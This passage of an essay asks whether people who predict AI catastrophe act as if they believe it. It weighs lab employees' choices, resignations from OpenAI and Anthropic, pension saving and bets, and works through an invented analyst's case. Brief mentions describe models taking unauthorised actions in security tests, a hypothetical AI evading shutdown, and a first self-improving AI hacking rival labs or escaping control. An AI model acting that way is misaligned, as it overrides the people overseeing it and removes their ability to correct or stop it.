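Anthropic has described its position as "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the forum user kouteiheika. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the front than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. kouteiheika objected, sarcastically asking what could be safer than helping the Pentagon kill people. Marks cites commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies keep building.

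Goedecke explains why it might matter so much who builds a very powerful AI first. Many researchers think an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, if someone works out alignment, which means giving AI goals that fit human values. Some also expect the first AI that can improve itself to become so much more capable than the others that its makers could stop every other project, by hacking the other labs, persuading them, or even destroying their data centres. Someone who believes all this should want to build that AI first and be terrified of somebody careless doing so instead.

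Working at an AI lab can be consistent with a high p(doom), as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose careless labs are certain to build superintelligence if a careful lab doesn't build it first. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if a careless lab is first and 20% if a careful lab is. If a careful lab that joins the race has a one-in-three chance of being first, joining lowers the overall risk from 40% to about 33% (a third of 20% plus two-thirds of 40%).

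But an extra competitor may make every lab hurry. If hurrying adds five percentage points to the risk, whichever lab wins, the total is about 38%, which is still below the 40% expected without the careful lab. If it adds ten points, the total is 43% and the careful lab has made things worse. The break-even point is 6.7 points, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure. An employee who accepts the five-point estimate can sincerely expect a 38% chance of catastrophe and still work at the lab because they think it lowers the risk.

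The industry's history gives some reason to fear the larger figure. One forum critic points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up SSI all began in the name of safety, but thinks they have greatly increased the danger. If each new group of worried people founds another lab because it distrusts the existing ones, the number of labs in the race will keep growing. Amodei himself took this path. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020.

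Someone who takes the careful-lab argument seriously should also work hard to end the race. The same critic guessed that Anthropic would have had about a 10% chance of reaching a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried, and suggested hiring top negotiators to work on it full time. Another commenter put the chance at 1% or 2% and worried that such a deal might break competition law. If an agreement would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, even a 1% chance of reaching it would save eight million lives on average, which would justify paying a lot of negotiators. Amodei's public call to slow down is what we would expect from someone who believes the argument, though it requires much less of him than an agreement would.

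### A 25% chance of a horrible mistake

In a forum discussion about whether people who work at AI labs are evil, one Anthropic employee wrote that they work on making models more capable because they think this lowers existential risk overall. But they put the chance that the work is a "horrible mistake", and "immensely harmful" to everyone, at about 25%.

That 25% is different from Amodei's. He was estimating how likely AI is to go badly, whereas the employee was estimating how likely it is that their own work makes things worse. Critics might think that nobody could sincerely hold the second belief and keep the job. Whether they could depends on how much good the work does if the employee is right (G) and how much harm it does if they are wrong (H). Staying does more good than harm on average when

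0.75 × G > 0.25 × H

which means that H must be less than three times G.

Suppose an employee has a 75% chance of being right that their work reduces the risk of human extinction, and that the work lowers the risk by one in a million if they are right. If it raises the risk by two in a million when they are wrong, staying lowers the risk by an average of 0.25 in a million, which is equivalent to saving 2,000 lives in a population of 8 billion. If it raises the risk by five in a million when they are wrong, staying causes an average of 4,000 deaths.

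The employee didn't say how large they thought the harm would be compared with the good. The two may be similar in size, because the work moves Anthropic ahead by the same distance either way, and the uncertainty is about whether that helps. But "horrible" and "immensely harmful" are much stronger words than the employee used for the benefit. If they meant those words literally, the harm could well be more than three times the good, and they should resign.

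The limit also shrinks quickly as the chance of a mistake rises. At 40% the harm must be less than one and a half times the good, and at 50% it must be smaller than the good. An employee whose salary depends on the answer should probably suspect that their first estimate of that chance is too low. They should also compare the job with their alternatives. If safety work elsewhere were certain to do half as much good as their present work might, staying would be better only if the harm in the bad case were smaller than the good in the good case.

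The employee had argued that working at an AI lab takes less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, because most lab staff don't think their work will do such harm. Others in the discussion disagreed. One noted that tobacco kills about eight million people a year while superintelligence could kill eight billion, and thought lab workers couldn't plead ignorance, since their own chief executives had acknowledged the danger. The critics also have a point about consent. A surgeon who saw a 25% chance that an operation was a horrible mistake would at least ask the patient, but nobody has asked the eight billion people at risk. These objections suggest that the employee may be doing wrong, but people can do wrong while believing everything they say.

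### When other things outweigh the fear

Some people may think the danger is real, doubt that their work reduces it, and do the work anyway. Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, came close to saying this in July 2025, after his company xAI released a new model. He thought AI would most likely be good, but had somewhat accepted that it might not be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Curiosity that strong could keep someone working on AI even if they expected a bad outcome.

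Others are afraid of what will happen without AI. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. Fortune (2025) describes this as the source of his urgency about AI's potential in medicine. Jaime Sevilla, director of the AI research group Epoch AI, has described a similar motive. He puts the chance that AI turns out bad for humans overall at 15%, but on balance he supports faster development. He wrote that a ten-year difference could matter a great deal to the health of his older relatives, and added that such a decision shouldn't be his to make alone.

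The hope of living to see AI cure ageing gives only some people a reason to hurry. Suppose AI will cure ageing if it goes well, but building it now carries a 25% risk of killing everyone, which ten more years of safety research would reduce to 15%. A 40-year-old man has roughly a 97% chance of living another ten years. If the labs go ahead now, his chance of reaching the cure is 75%. If they wait, it is 97% of 85%, or about 82%, so he should prefer to wait even if he cares only about himself. An 80-year-old man has perhaps a one-in-three chance of living another ten years, so waiting would lower his chance from 75% to about 28%. Most lab researchers are much closer to 40 than to 80, so unless they are thinking of their parents or doubt that a delay would help, personal hope of a cure is a poor reason for them to rush.

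Money is a simpler explanation. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, one hundred-thousandth of Anthropic is worth $15 million. If resigning lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, the benefit to the owner of that stake's own survival would be worth about ten cents, by the same calculation as for the engineer considering AI policy. Someone who cares mainly about their own family could stay for the money even if they expected a catastrophe.

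People at the labs say that motives are mixed. A DeepMind employee, replying to a writer who found it hard to trust that safety researchers cared about safety, said that reducing existential risk was a fairly large part of their motivation, though far from all of it. They would have been "completely shocked" if half of the safety staff they had in mind were not highly motivated by it, but thought scepticism was more reasonable towards senior leaders, whose incentives are messier. The employee has a stake in the answer, but has also watched these people choose projects and argue about them.

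### Why having the job settles so little

Someone who works at an AI lab while predicting catastrophe may be lying about the danger, may sincerely believe that careful labs should build AI before careless ones do, or may be frightened but need the money. Their employment alone doesn't show which of these is true. Interviewing staff doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who found the danger unbearable has already left or never applied.

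Their conduct should differ more when something changes, as the table sets out. It describes tendencies, and plenty of people would be exceptions.

| What happens | The talk is marketing | They believe the careful-lab argument | Pay or curiosity outweighs the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful lab offers more money | Accepts | Refuses | Often accepts |
| The employer drops a safety promise | Repeats the new slogan | Reconsiders whether this is still the careful lab | Worries, and stays |
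| All the leading labs offer to slow down together | Looks for a loophole | Is relieved | Agrees, with regrets |
| A condition they set for quitting comes true | Set no such condition | Quits | Finds a reason to wait |

The Anthropic employee with the 25% estimate wrote that capabilities work at other AI labs is probably quite bad for the world, which makes the first of these tests possible. If they moved to one of those labs for a higher salary without explaining what had changed, their argument for working at Anthropic would look like an excuse.

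A condition for quitting is useful only if the employee writes it down before it comes true, makes it specific, and shows it to someone outside the company. "I'll leave if things get too dangerous" is too vague, because an employee who wants to stay can always decide that things aren't dangerous enough yet. "I'll leave if we train a model that can do most of our research before an outside team has approved the safety plan" would be much harder to evade. Unlike the man with the invisible dragon, an employee who announces such a condition says in advance which result would make them act.

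Public dissent is also evidence that people believe what they say, but its strength depends on how much they risk by dissenting. More than 1,300 people signed the July letter, so each took a fairly small risk. Hubinger and Marks took a larger one by publicly backing a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

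### Two people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who decided against a second child, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He expected to lose them, but OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept them.

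His refusal to sign is about as informative as a single act can be. He had already given up his salary by then, so the $1.7 million was the price of being free to speak. Someone who only professed to be worried could have signed, kept the shares and still talked about the danger in general terms. Giving up the money was probably also easier if he doubted that the world would last long enough for him to spend it, which makes the refusal better evidence of what he expects. He gained a reputation as a man of principle, but few people would give up most of what they own for that.

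The value of what Jacob Coxon gave up is harder to estimate. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there, having spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six months. By leaving, he gave up shares he would have received two months later, shortly before the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

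That is a good reply to anyone who thinks his warning was marketing for Anthropic. He does still own shares in OpenAI, and his post might have raised or lowered their value. But he had also told the public that neither company was acting responsibly, which wouldn't help him get another job in the industry.

Coxon's criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly match two explanations of why people stay. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is close to accusing them of claiming to believe in a danger they don't expect. He thought Anthropic staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His impression deserves some weight because he had worked at both companies, but it is one man's view of several thousand people.

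Journalists complained that Coxon's warning was too vague to use. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he named no project to shut down, offered no documents and proposed no law. She quotes the technology writer Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and the reporter Ian Krietzberg, who said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing new about what they did. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

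These are fair complaints about how useful the warning was, but they don't count against his sincerity. Someone can be frightened of where a race is heading without having a scandal to report. Forlini concedes this, and says that giving up the shares shows he is willing to lose money for what he says he believes.

Neither man's case shows what most worried employees do. Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, and Axios (2026) described more departures and warnings in February 2026. These departures are few compared with the 1,300 people who signed the letter. Evidently, most people who are worried enough to sign something either aren't worried enough to leave or think they can do more good by staying.

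### The dispute over Anthropic

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if its rivals carried on. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. Khlaaf thought the company was abandoning its veneer of safety.

A believer in the careful-lab argument can defend the decision. If a pause by Anthropic alone would give a careless competitor the lead, keeping the promise could raise the risk. But this was equally true when the company made the promise, and the same defence is available whenever a promise becomes inconvenient. If a careful lab should keep going when the danger is low, because it has no need to stop, and also when the danger is high, because the race matters more, it is fair to ask what would make it stop. Without an answer, the argument is compatible with anything the company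 does, so the company's conduct can't show whether its leaders believe it.

The change should have been a good test for employees who had joined because of the pause promise, but the best-known departures don't provide one. Coxon joined after Anthropic had dropped the promise. Another researcher announced his departure earlier in February, before the change, and his letter, quoted by ArcaMax, said the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. A proper test would require asking employees who joined before 2026 what they thought of the promise when they joined and whether they think less of the company now.

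On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The coalition accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its pause policy and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

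The signers have very different views about the danger. Nate Soares, who has stopped saving for retirement, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signers have worked on rival projects, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. The "safety branding" charge suggests the company uses the warnings to sell itself. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", and the leaders of such a company would not be lying.

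Anthropic had already given one answer in September, when Coxon resigned. It said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both that claim and the statement could be true, because the safest of several dangerous companies may still be dangerous. The careful-lab argument requires only that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and that its presence doesn't speed up the race too much.

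Amodei gave a fuller answer at the stock exchange on 19 November. *The making of Anthropic* reports that he promised the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and wouldn't give in to business or political pressure on safety. He also defended a "race to the top", in which a company that takes safety seriously inspires others to copy it.

His promise to pace training has no threshold or date, so it will be difficult to say whether he has broken it. The company also told investors in its draft prospectus that it needed to keep releasing new models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). There is some evidence that Anthropic will stop when something goes wrong. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models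 that had taken unauthorised actions during security tests, though both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Anthropic took those steps before it had public shareholders. If it pauses again and its rivals don't, the fall in its share price will give outsiders a rough idea of what the decision cost.

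## When words and conduct differ, what explains it

Suppose a speaker has named an outcome and a date, a critic has calculated that someone with the speaker's forecast and wishes would act differently, and the speaker agrees about the facts. At least seven explanations could still account for the gap between words and conduct, and only some of them mean that the speaker doesn't expect a catastrophe. Asking the speaker which one applies won't help much, because people often don't know. But the explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, so the critic can look at how the speaker acts in those.

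### People who may not expect what they say

Someone with belief in belief has excuses ready before anyone runs a test, like the man with the invisible dragon. With AI, a useful question is what would surprise the speaker over the next few years. A commenter who works with language models gave a troubling answer under Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a LessWrong post about fear of AI. The commenter thought a single insight would close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI, but wouldn't say what it was in case somebody built it. They also called 2028 a terrible year to check, because a coming disaster and a fizzle would look much the same until then. Someone else objected that nobody could refute an idea the commenter wouldn't share.

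The commenter's history suggests a real belief, although this sounds a lot like an inaudible dragon. In the mid-2000s they expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 they had moved away from that forecast, largely because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and they returned to it once something did. People protecting a belief don't usually give it up for years when the evidence goes against it. The commenter had also written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe, which would be better evidence if another person held a copy.

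People can also express a belief to show which group they belong to. Someone with belief in belief says the same thing to everyone, including themselves, whereas someone signalling membership has reason to do so only around people who recognise the signal. If someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60% at a gathering of safety researchers but tells their brother-in-law "there are some risks", the number probably serves to show that they belong to the group. By contrast, the executives who, according to Jacob Coxon, express fear privately and choose calmer words for the press would be hiding a belief.

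Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated, says in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He says some then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said in public. If attention and praise have had this effect on someone, their p(doom) should have risen more after successful speeches than after surprising new models, which a critic could check by comparing dates.

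Other people give a number only because somebody asked for one, as many investors do with stock returns. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute polled researchers on long-term AI risk in early 2021. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, he reports that many called their probabilities uncertain or unstable, or said they might answer differently if they thought longer. He also warned that a forum discussion may have anchored some answers, and that respondents who knew he considered the risk high may have wanted to please him.

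Numbers like these should change when the question is reworded or asked again six months later. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its surveys of AI researchers by pointing out that four versions of the extinction question got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. That shows the group's median is stable, but not that any individual's answer is. If everyone picked a number at random from the same range, every large group would still have roughly the same median. Asking the same people the same question a year later would be a better check.

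People may also take their forecast from someone they trust. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, made very fast AI progress vivid to a wide audience. Readers who went by the title would have picked up the date 2027, but the median dates that Kokotajlo and his coauthors gave in a footnote on the front page were somewhat later. People who have taken a forecast from an expert often can't say what would change it, other than the expert changing theirs.

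People can sincerely believe something on an expert's word, and act on it. Most people who take a statin do so because they trust a doctor's judgement. But someone who adopts an expert's probability without knowing the reasoning behind it may not know what it implies for a decision the expert never mentioned.

### People who expect it and carry on

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway with a drop of thousands of feet beneath it. Some visitors cling to the side, even though they wouldn't have stepped onto the glass if they doubted it would hold. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, coined the word "alief" for the automatic bundle of appearance, feeling and readiness to act that their surroundings trigger alongside their belief. These visitors believe that the floor is safe but alieve something like "Not a safe place to be!"

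Gendler's own example is less dramatic. After flying to Baltimore without a wallet, Gendler borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining why the cash was needed, Gendler began rummaging in a bag for the missing wallet to put it in. This wasn't deceit, self-deception or doubt, and it wasn't forgetting, since the missing wallet was the subject of the conversation. When asked to bet, people in this state bet on what they say they believe.

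People who predict an AI catastrophe have the opposite mismatch, because they believe they are in danger but feel safe. Nothing in an ordinary day at home sets off a fear of superintelligence. Alief therefore explains quite well how the festival professor could joke about extinction, and why Julia Wise pictures her children at college. It explains less well how someone fills in a pension form after thinking it over, because a deliberate choice about money should follow belief rather than alief.

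Habit can keep an old pension contribution going, though. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Ben, who learns from an email that a bridge on his way to work has closed. He still drives towards it the next day and the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop. Philosophers disagree about whether the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments in such cases, or whether real belief conflicts with something like alief, an automatic, habitual response. Crane and Farkas (2022) list accounts of both kinds in *The Limits of the Doxastic*. A critic doesn't need to settle this to notice how Ben reacts to a reminder. He smacks his forehead when he sees the bridge, whereas someone with belief in belief would give a reason for taking that road.

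People can also accept a fact without working out what it means for them. In a parable on LessWrong, a man's invisible dragon is real. He correctly predicts that it will leave footprints in flour and eat the neighbourhood dogs, then opens the garage to show a visitor and gets eaten. In a commenter's industrial version, a maintenance worker is supposed to wait for a tank's pressure to reach zero before opening its door. The gauge reads one pound per square inch, which seems negligible, so he undoes the latches. On a 60-by-30-inch door that is 1,800 pounds of force, and the door kills him. Someone who puts the risk from AI at "about 3% a year" may likewise never have worked out what that does to their chance of living to retire.

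If a belief has failed to sink in, making it vivid should change what the person does without changing their probability estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described something like this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. He used to take his gut doubts seriously, on the theory that gut feelings evolved to detect real dangers such as tigers, while abstract talk is often about belonging to a tribe. Then developments he had predicted in the abstract began to happen and came to feel real to him, and he now trusts the feeling of unreality less. He also tries to imagine looking a superintelligent machine in the eye. A commenter on *Striving to Accept*, another LessWrong post, recommends sets of questions, some from cognitive behavioural therapy, to help people feel what they already accept.

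Weakness of will differs from this because weak-willed people notice the conflict and usually regret giving in. They tend to welcome commitments that bind them, such as a donation that starts automatically in January. Weakness of will explains a failure to march or change jobs better than it explains a full pension, because temptation mostly leads people to spend rather than save. With pensions, it usually means never getting round to the paperwork.

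Finally, someone who expects catastrophe may behave normally on purpose. One LessWrong writer who worries about AI points out that people who expect a normal future have a standard plan to follow (a degree, a suit, a house, a pension), while people who don't must invent their own. Odd financial choices also make colleagues and relatives trust a person less, which matters most to campaigners. The writer imagines a sceptical official asking a campaigner about retirement savings. The campaigner says the money went on enjoying civilisation's pleasures before they end and on a bunker full of weapons and tinned food, and the official walks away. If the campaigner had kept the pension, the official would have asked why anyone should take the warning seriously.

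This is a good reason to conform, but it applies only to conduct that other people can see, and only to people who have somebody to persuade. No official will learn whether a campaigner takes life-extension supplements or gives money anonymously, so if the campaigner's private choices are as ordinary as the public ones, this reason doesn't explain the private ones. It doesn't excuse silence either, and the same writer thinks the professor could have been more convincing just by showing that he had thought about what his forecast meant for his own life.

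### When the fear comes first

Some people suspect that those who predict catastrophe really do expect it, but only because they were frightened to begin with. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, came to this view after deciding in 2020 that fear of the end of the world had become "like an addictive drug" in Valentine's own life.

Valentine's post suggests that many clever people carry distress from before they could speak. They can't recognise it as distress, so it shapes how they see the whole world, and they cry for help by describing how doomed everyone is. Agreement from others feels a little like being heard but never comforts them, so the stories get worse. Valentine isn't attached to the details and accepts that AI poses a real problem. The broader claim is that frightening ideas spread partly because they are frightening, so forecasts could keep getting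 more dire without any disaster getting closer.

If this is right, words and conduct might still match, since a terrified person could empty their pension. Valentine points out that a strong argument for doom can't rule out this explanation either, because frightened people would also find and repeat strong arguments. Valentine therefore proposed that if the situation in 2028 still felt basically as it did in 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

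Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was a bad test, because most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought the most likely period was 2032 to 2037. The arithmetic supports him, since someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction within 20 years, with the risk constant over time, should see a 92% chance of surviving the first two and a half years. If 2028 passed without catastrophe, they would learn almost nothing about whether their forecast was right. Valentine conceded that the date didn't work as hoped, but remained suspicious of any forecast that nobody could check for a decade.

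Other replies suggested better signs. One commenter noted that predicting when AI will arrive is far more gripping than it is important for strategy, while technical research on how models work inside is important but not very gripping. People driven by fear would therefore be expected to spend too much time on dates. The commenter's impression was that most people involved in AI safety are driven by fear. Another proposed using a standard mood questionnaire to test whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation then become less convinced. A third thought that people often use apocalypse as an excuse to ignore smaller troubles, in which case they would neglect the dishes and overdue bills but not anything they enjoy.

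People's reactions to good news are also informative. Valentine wondered whether *AI 2027* gave sincere dates or was meant to scare people. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. His estimate had since lengthened by about a year, and he said this had been "really nice, psychologically". We have only his word for that, but someone who needed to believe in doom would probably not feel that way. Violet Hour, who writes about how effective altruists reason, suggests a more demanding version of this test. People who predict doom often say it would be a huge relief to be wrong. They would surely welcome a reprieve that left their old forecast looking reasonable, but it is less clear that they would welcome learning the forecast had been foolish all along.

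Several people objected to the whole approach. One said the trauma theory was too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that opponents are wrong and then explaining how they got that way. Another said that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to control it is dangerous whether or not Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were held as babies. They are right that the theory can't refute an argument. Valentine replied that fear may still affect which arguments people repeat and how bad they make things sound.

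### The same test for people who think AI is safe

Sceptics can be insincere too, but betting is an even poorer test of their sincerity. Valentine was willing to bet that humanity would survive until 2040, but called the bet silly because nobody could collect if humanity didn't. Vasco Grilo did have something to lose, because he paid first. But his terms would have suited anyone who put the risk below about 40%, so the bet doesn't establish that he believes his own, far lower estimate.

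Odds that matched a sceptic's beliefs would have to be much less generous. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1 in 1,000 should be content to lend $1,000 until then for ordinary interest plus about one dollar. But no loan is repaid after extinction, so anyone who owns a government bond has already accepted similar odds, probably without thinking about AI.

Bets on earlier events work better. Carlsmith points out that your present probability limits how much you can expect to change your mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance can't also think there's more than a 10% chance that they'll one day put it at 10%, because their average future estimate would then be above 1%. Likewise, a sceptic at 0.01% should see at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 1%. They could name an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, such as an AI evading every shutdown attempt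 for a month, and offer odds of 99 to 1 against it.

A sceptic who can't name such an event, or who names one and then calls it fairly likely, is less certain than they claim. Refusing the bet is weaker evidence of doubt. Staking $9,900 to win $100 is a poor use of money even for someone who is sure to win, since the stake could earn about $500 a year elsewhere at 5%. Critics who accept that excuse from sceptics should accept similar ones from pessimists. Some sceptics do ask for bets. Scott Alexander had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, and one sceptic challenged him to bet on employment in those jobs. The sceptic was willing to settle the bet in 2027, 2029 or 2030.

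Confident sceptics may also be giving numbers they have never examined. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read them.

The many researchers who give about 5% in surveys are harder to judge. Their pension saving isn't evidence either way, because so small a risk should barely change how much they save. Their work should be better evidence. A 5% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and an engineer who saw a 5% chance of a new bridge collapsing wouldn't open it. Bensinger has complained that the field doesn't behave as if it believed its own survey answers. In a 2022 survey, 48% of the machine-learning researchers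 who replied gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, yet they seemed to him far less concerned in public than those answers would warrant.

Bensinger thinks many of them are waiting for a clear signal that it is acceptable to worry, and that each looks calm because the others do. A commenter replied that most have no settled expectation and don't seriously consider extinction as an outcome. Only about 17% of those invited to the survey responded, so the figure may also overstate how worried the field is.

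If Bensinger is right, researchers would start acting once respected colleagues speak up, whereas if the commenter is right, they would disown the number when somebody holds them to it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam came close to doing that. He answered a survey by AI Impacts and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism. He is only one person, but his regret is a reason for critics to be careful about quoting the 5% as what the field believes.

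### One case from start to finish

Ruth, an invented 40-year-old policy analyst who advises legislators on AI, says her p(doom) is 50%. She means a 50% chance that humans go extinct before she turns 65, with the same risk each year, about 2.7%.

The critic notices that Ruth still pays 15% of her salary into a pension. Her forecast would justify only a small cut in those payments, so the critic rightly stops counting them as evidence that she doesn't believe it. Ruth hasn't borrowed heavily either, but her forecast would make a loan worthwhile only at a real interest rate below 2.8%, and no bank will offer her that.

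Ruth's giving, by contrast, does not fit what she says. She says that strangers' lives matter as much as her own, that a treaty is the best hope, and that the campaign for one badly needs money. She has $60,000 in savings beyond her pension and no plans for it. Someone with her forecast and stated aims would have given the campaign some of it, but she has never given anything.

Ruth worked out her estimate in a long article in 2022 and has revised it twice since, so she probably didn't borrow it or invent it for an interviewer. That leaves four explanations, if the critic treats weakness of will and a belief that hasn't sunk in as one. Suppose each starts with a probability of 25%. Ruth says that officials would stop trusting her if they saw her name on a list of donors, but the campaign accepts anonymous gifts. She gives her sister, who thinks the whole subject is nonsense, the same 50%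 estimate she gives everyone else. When a friend mentions the anonymous gifts, Ruth is embarrassed, sets up a monthly payment, and is still paying a year later. The middle columns of the table give invented probabilities of seeing each of these observations under each explanation.

| Explanation | Tells her sister 50% | Had given nothing, even anonymously | Starts giving when reminded, and continues | Chance after all three |
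|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in belief | 80% | 90% | 10% | 13% |
| Badge of membership | 20% | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| Weak will, or a belief that hasn't sunk in | 80% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| Deliberate conformity | 80% | 20% | 60% | 17% |

The last column comes from multiplying the three probabilities in each row and dividing by the total for all four rows. Ruth's own explanation ends up with a low probability, because conformity gave her no reason to avoid anonymous gifts. But under the two most likely explanations she expects what she predicts, so the critic's confidence that she does should rise from 50% to 84%. If she had answered her friend with a new reason to wait, it would have fallen to 28%. These figures rest on guesses, and Ruth may have more than one motive. Still, most of the change comes from what she did after the reminder, which the critic would have missed by considering only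 her pension.

### Sincerity and truth

Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% before hearing Ruth, and thinks analysts like her are three times as likely to predict a catastrophe when one is coming as when one isn't. Her forecast should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If the listener then learns that she would have said the same thing whatever the evidence, the estimate should return to 10%. It shouldn't fall any lower, because her insincerity isn't evidence of safety.

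Ruth's sincerity alone doesn't make her forecast good evidence. If Valentine's theory were true of her, she would fully expect extinction and might give away everything she owned, but she would have made the same forecast in a safe world. If a hundred people sincerely adopted her numbers, their forecasts would add no evidence beyond hers.

Her arguments don't depend on her character in this way. Ng lists many selfish reasons for spreading fear of AI but says any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about the substance. A virologist could judge the festival professor's supervirus story without knowing about his pension.
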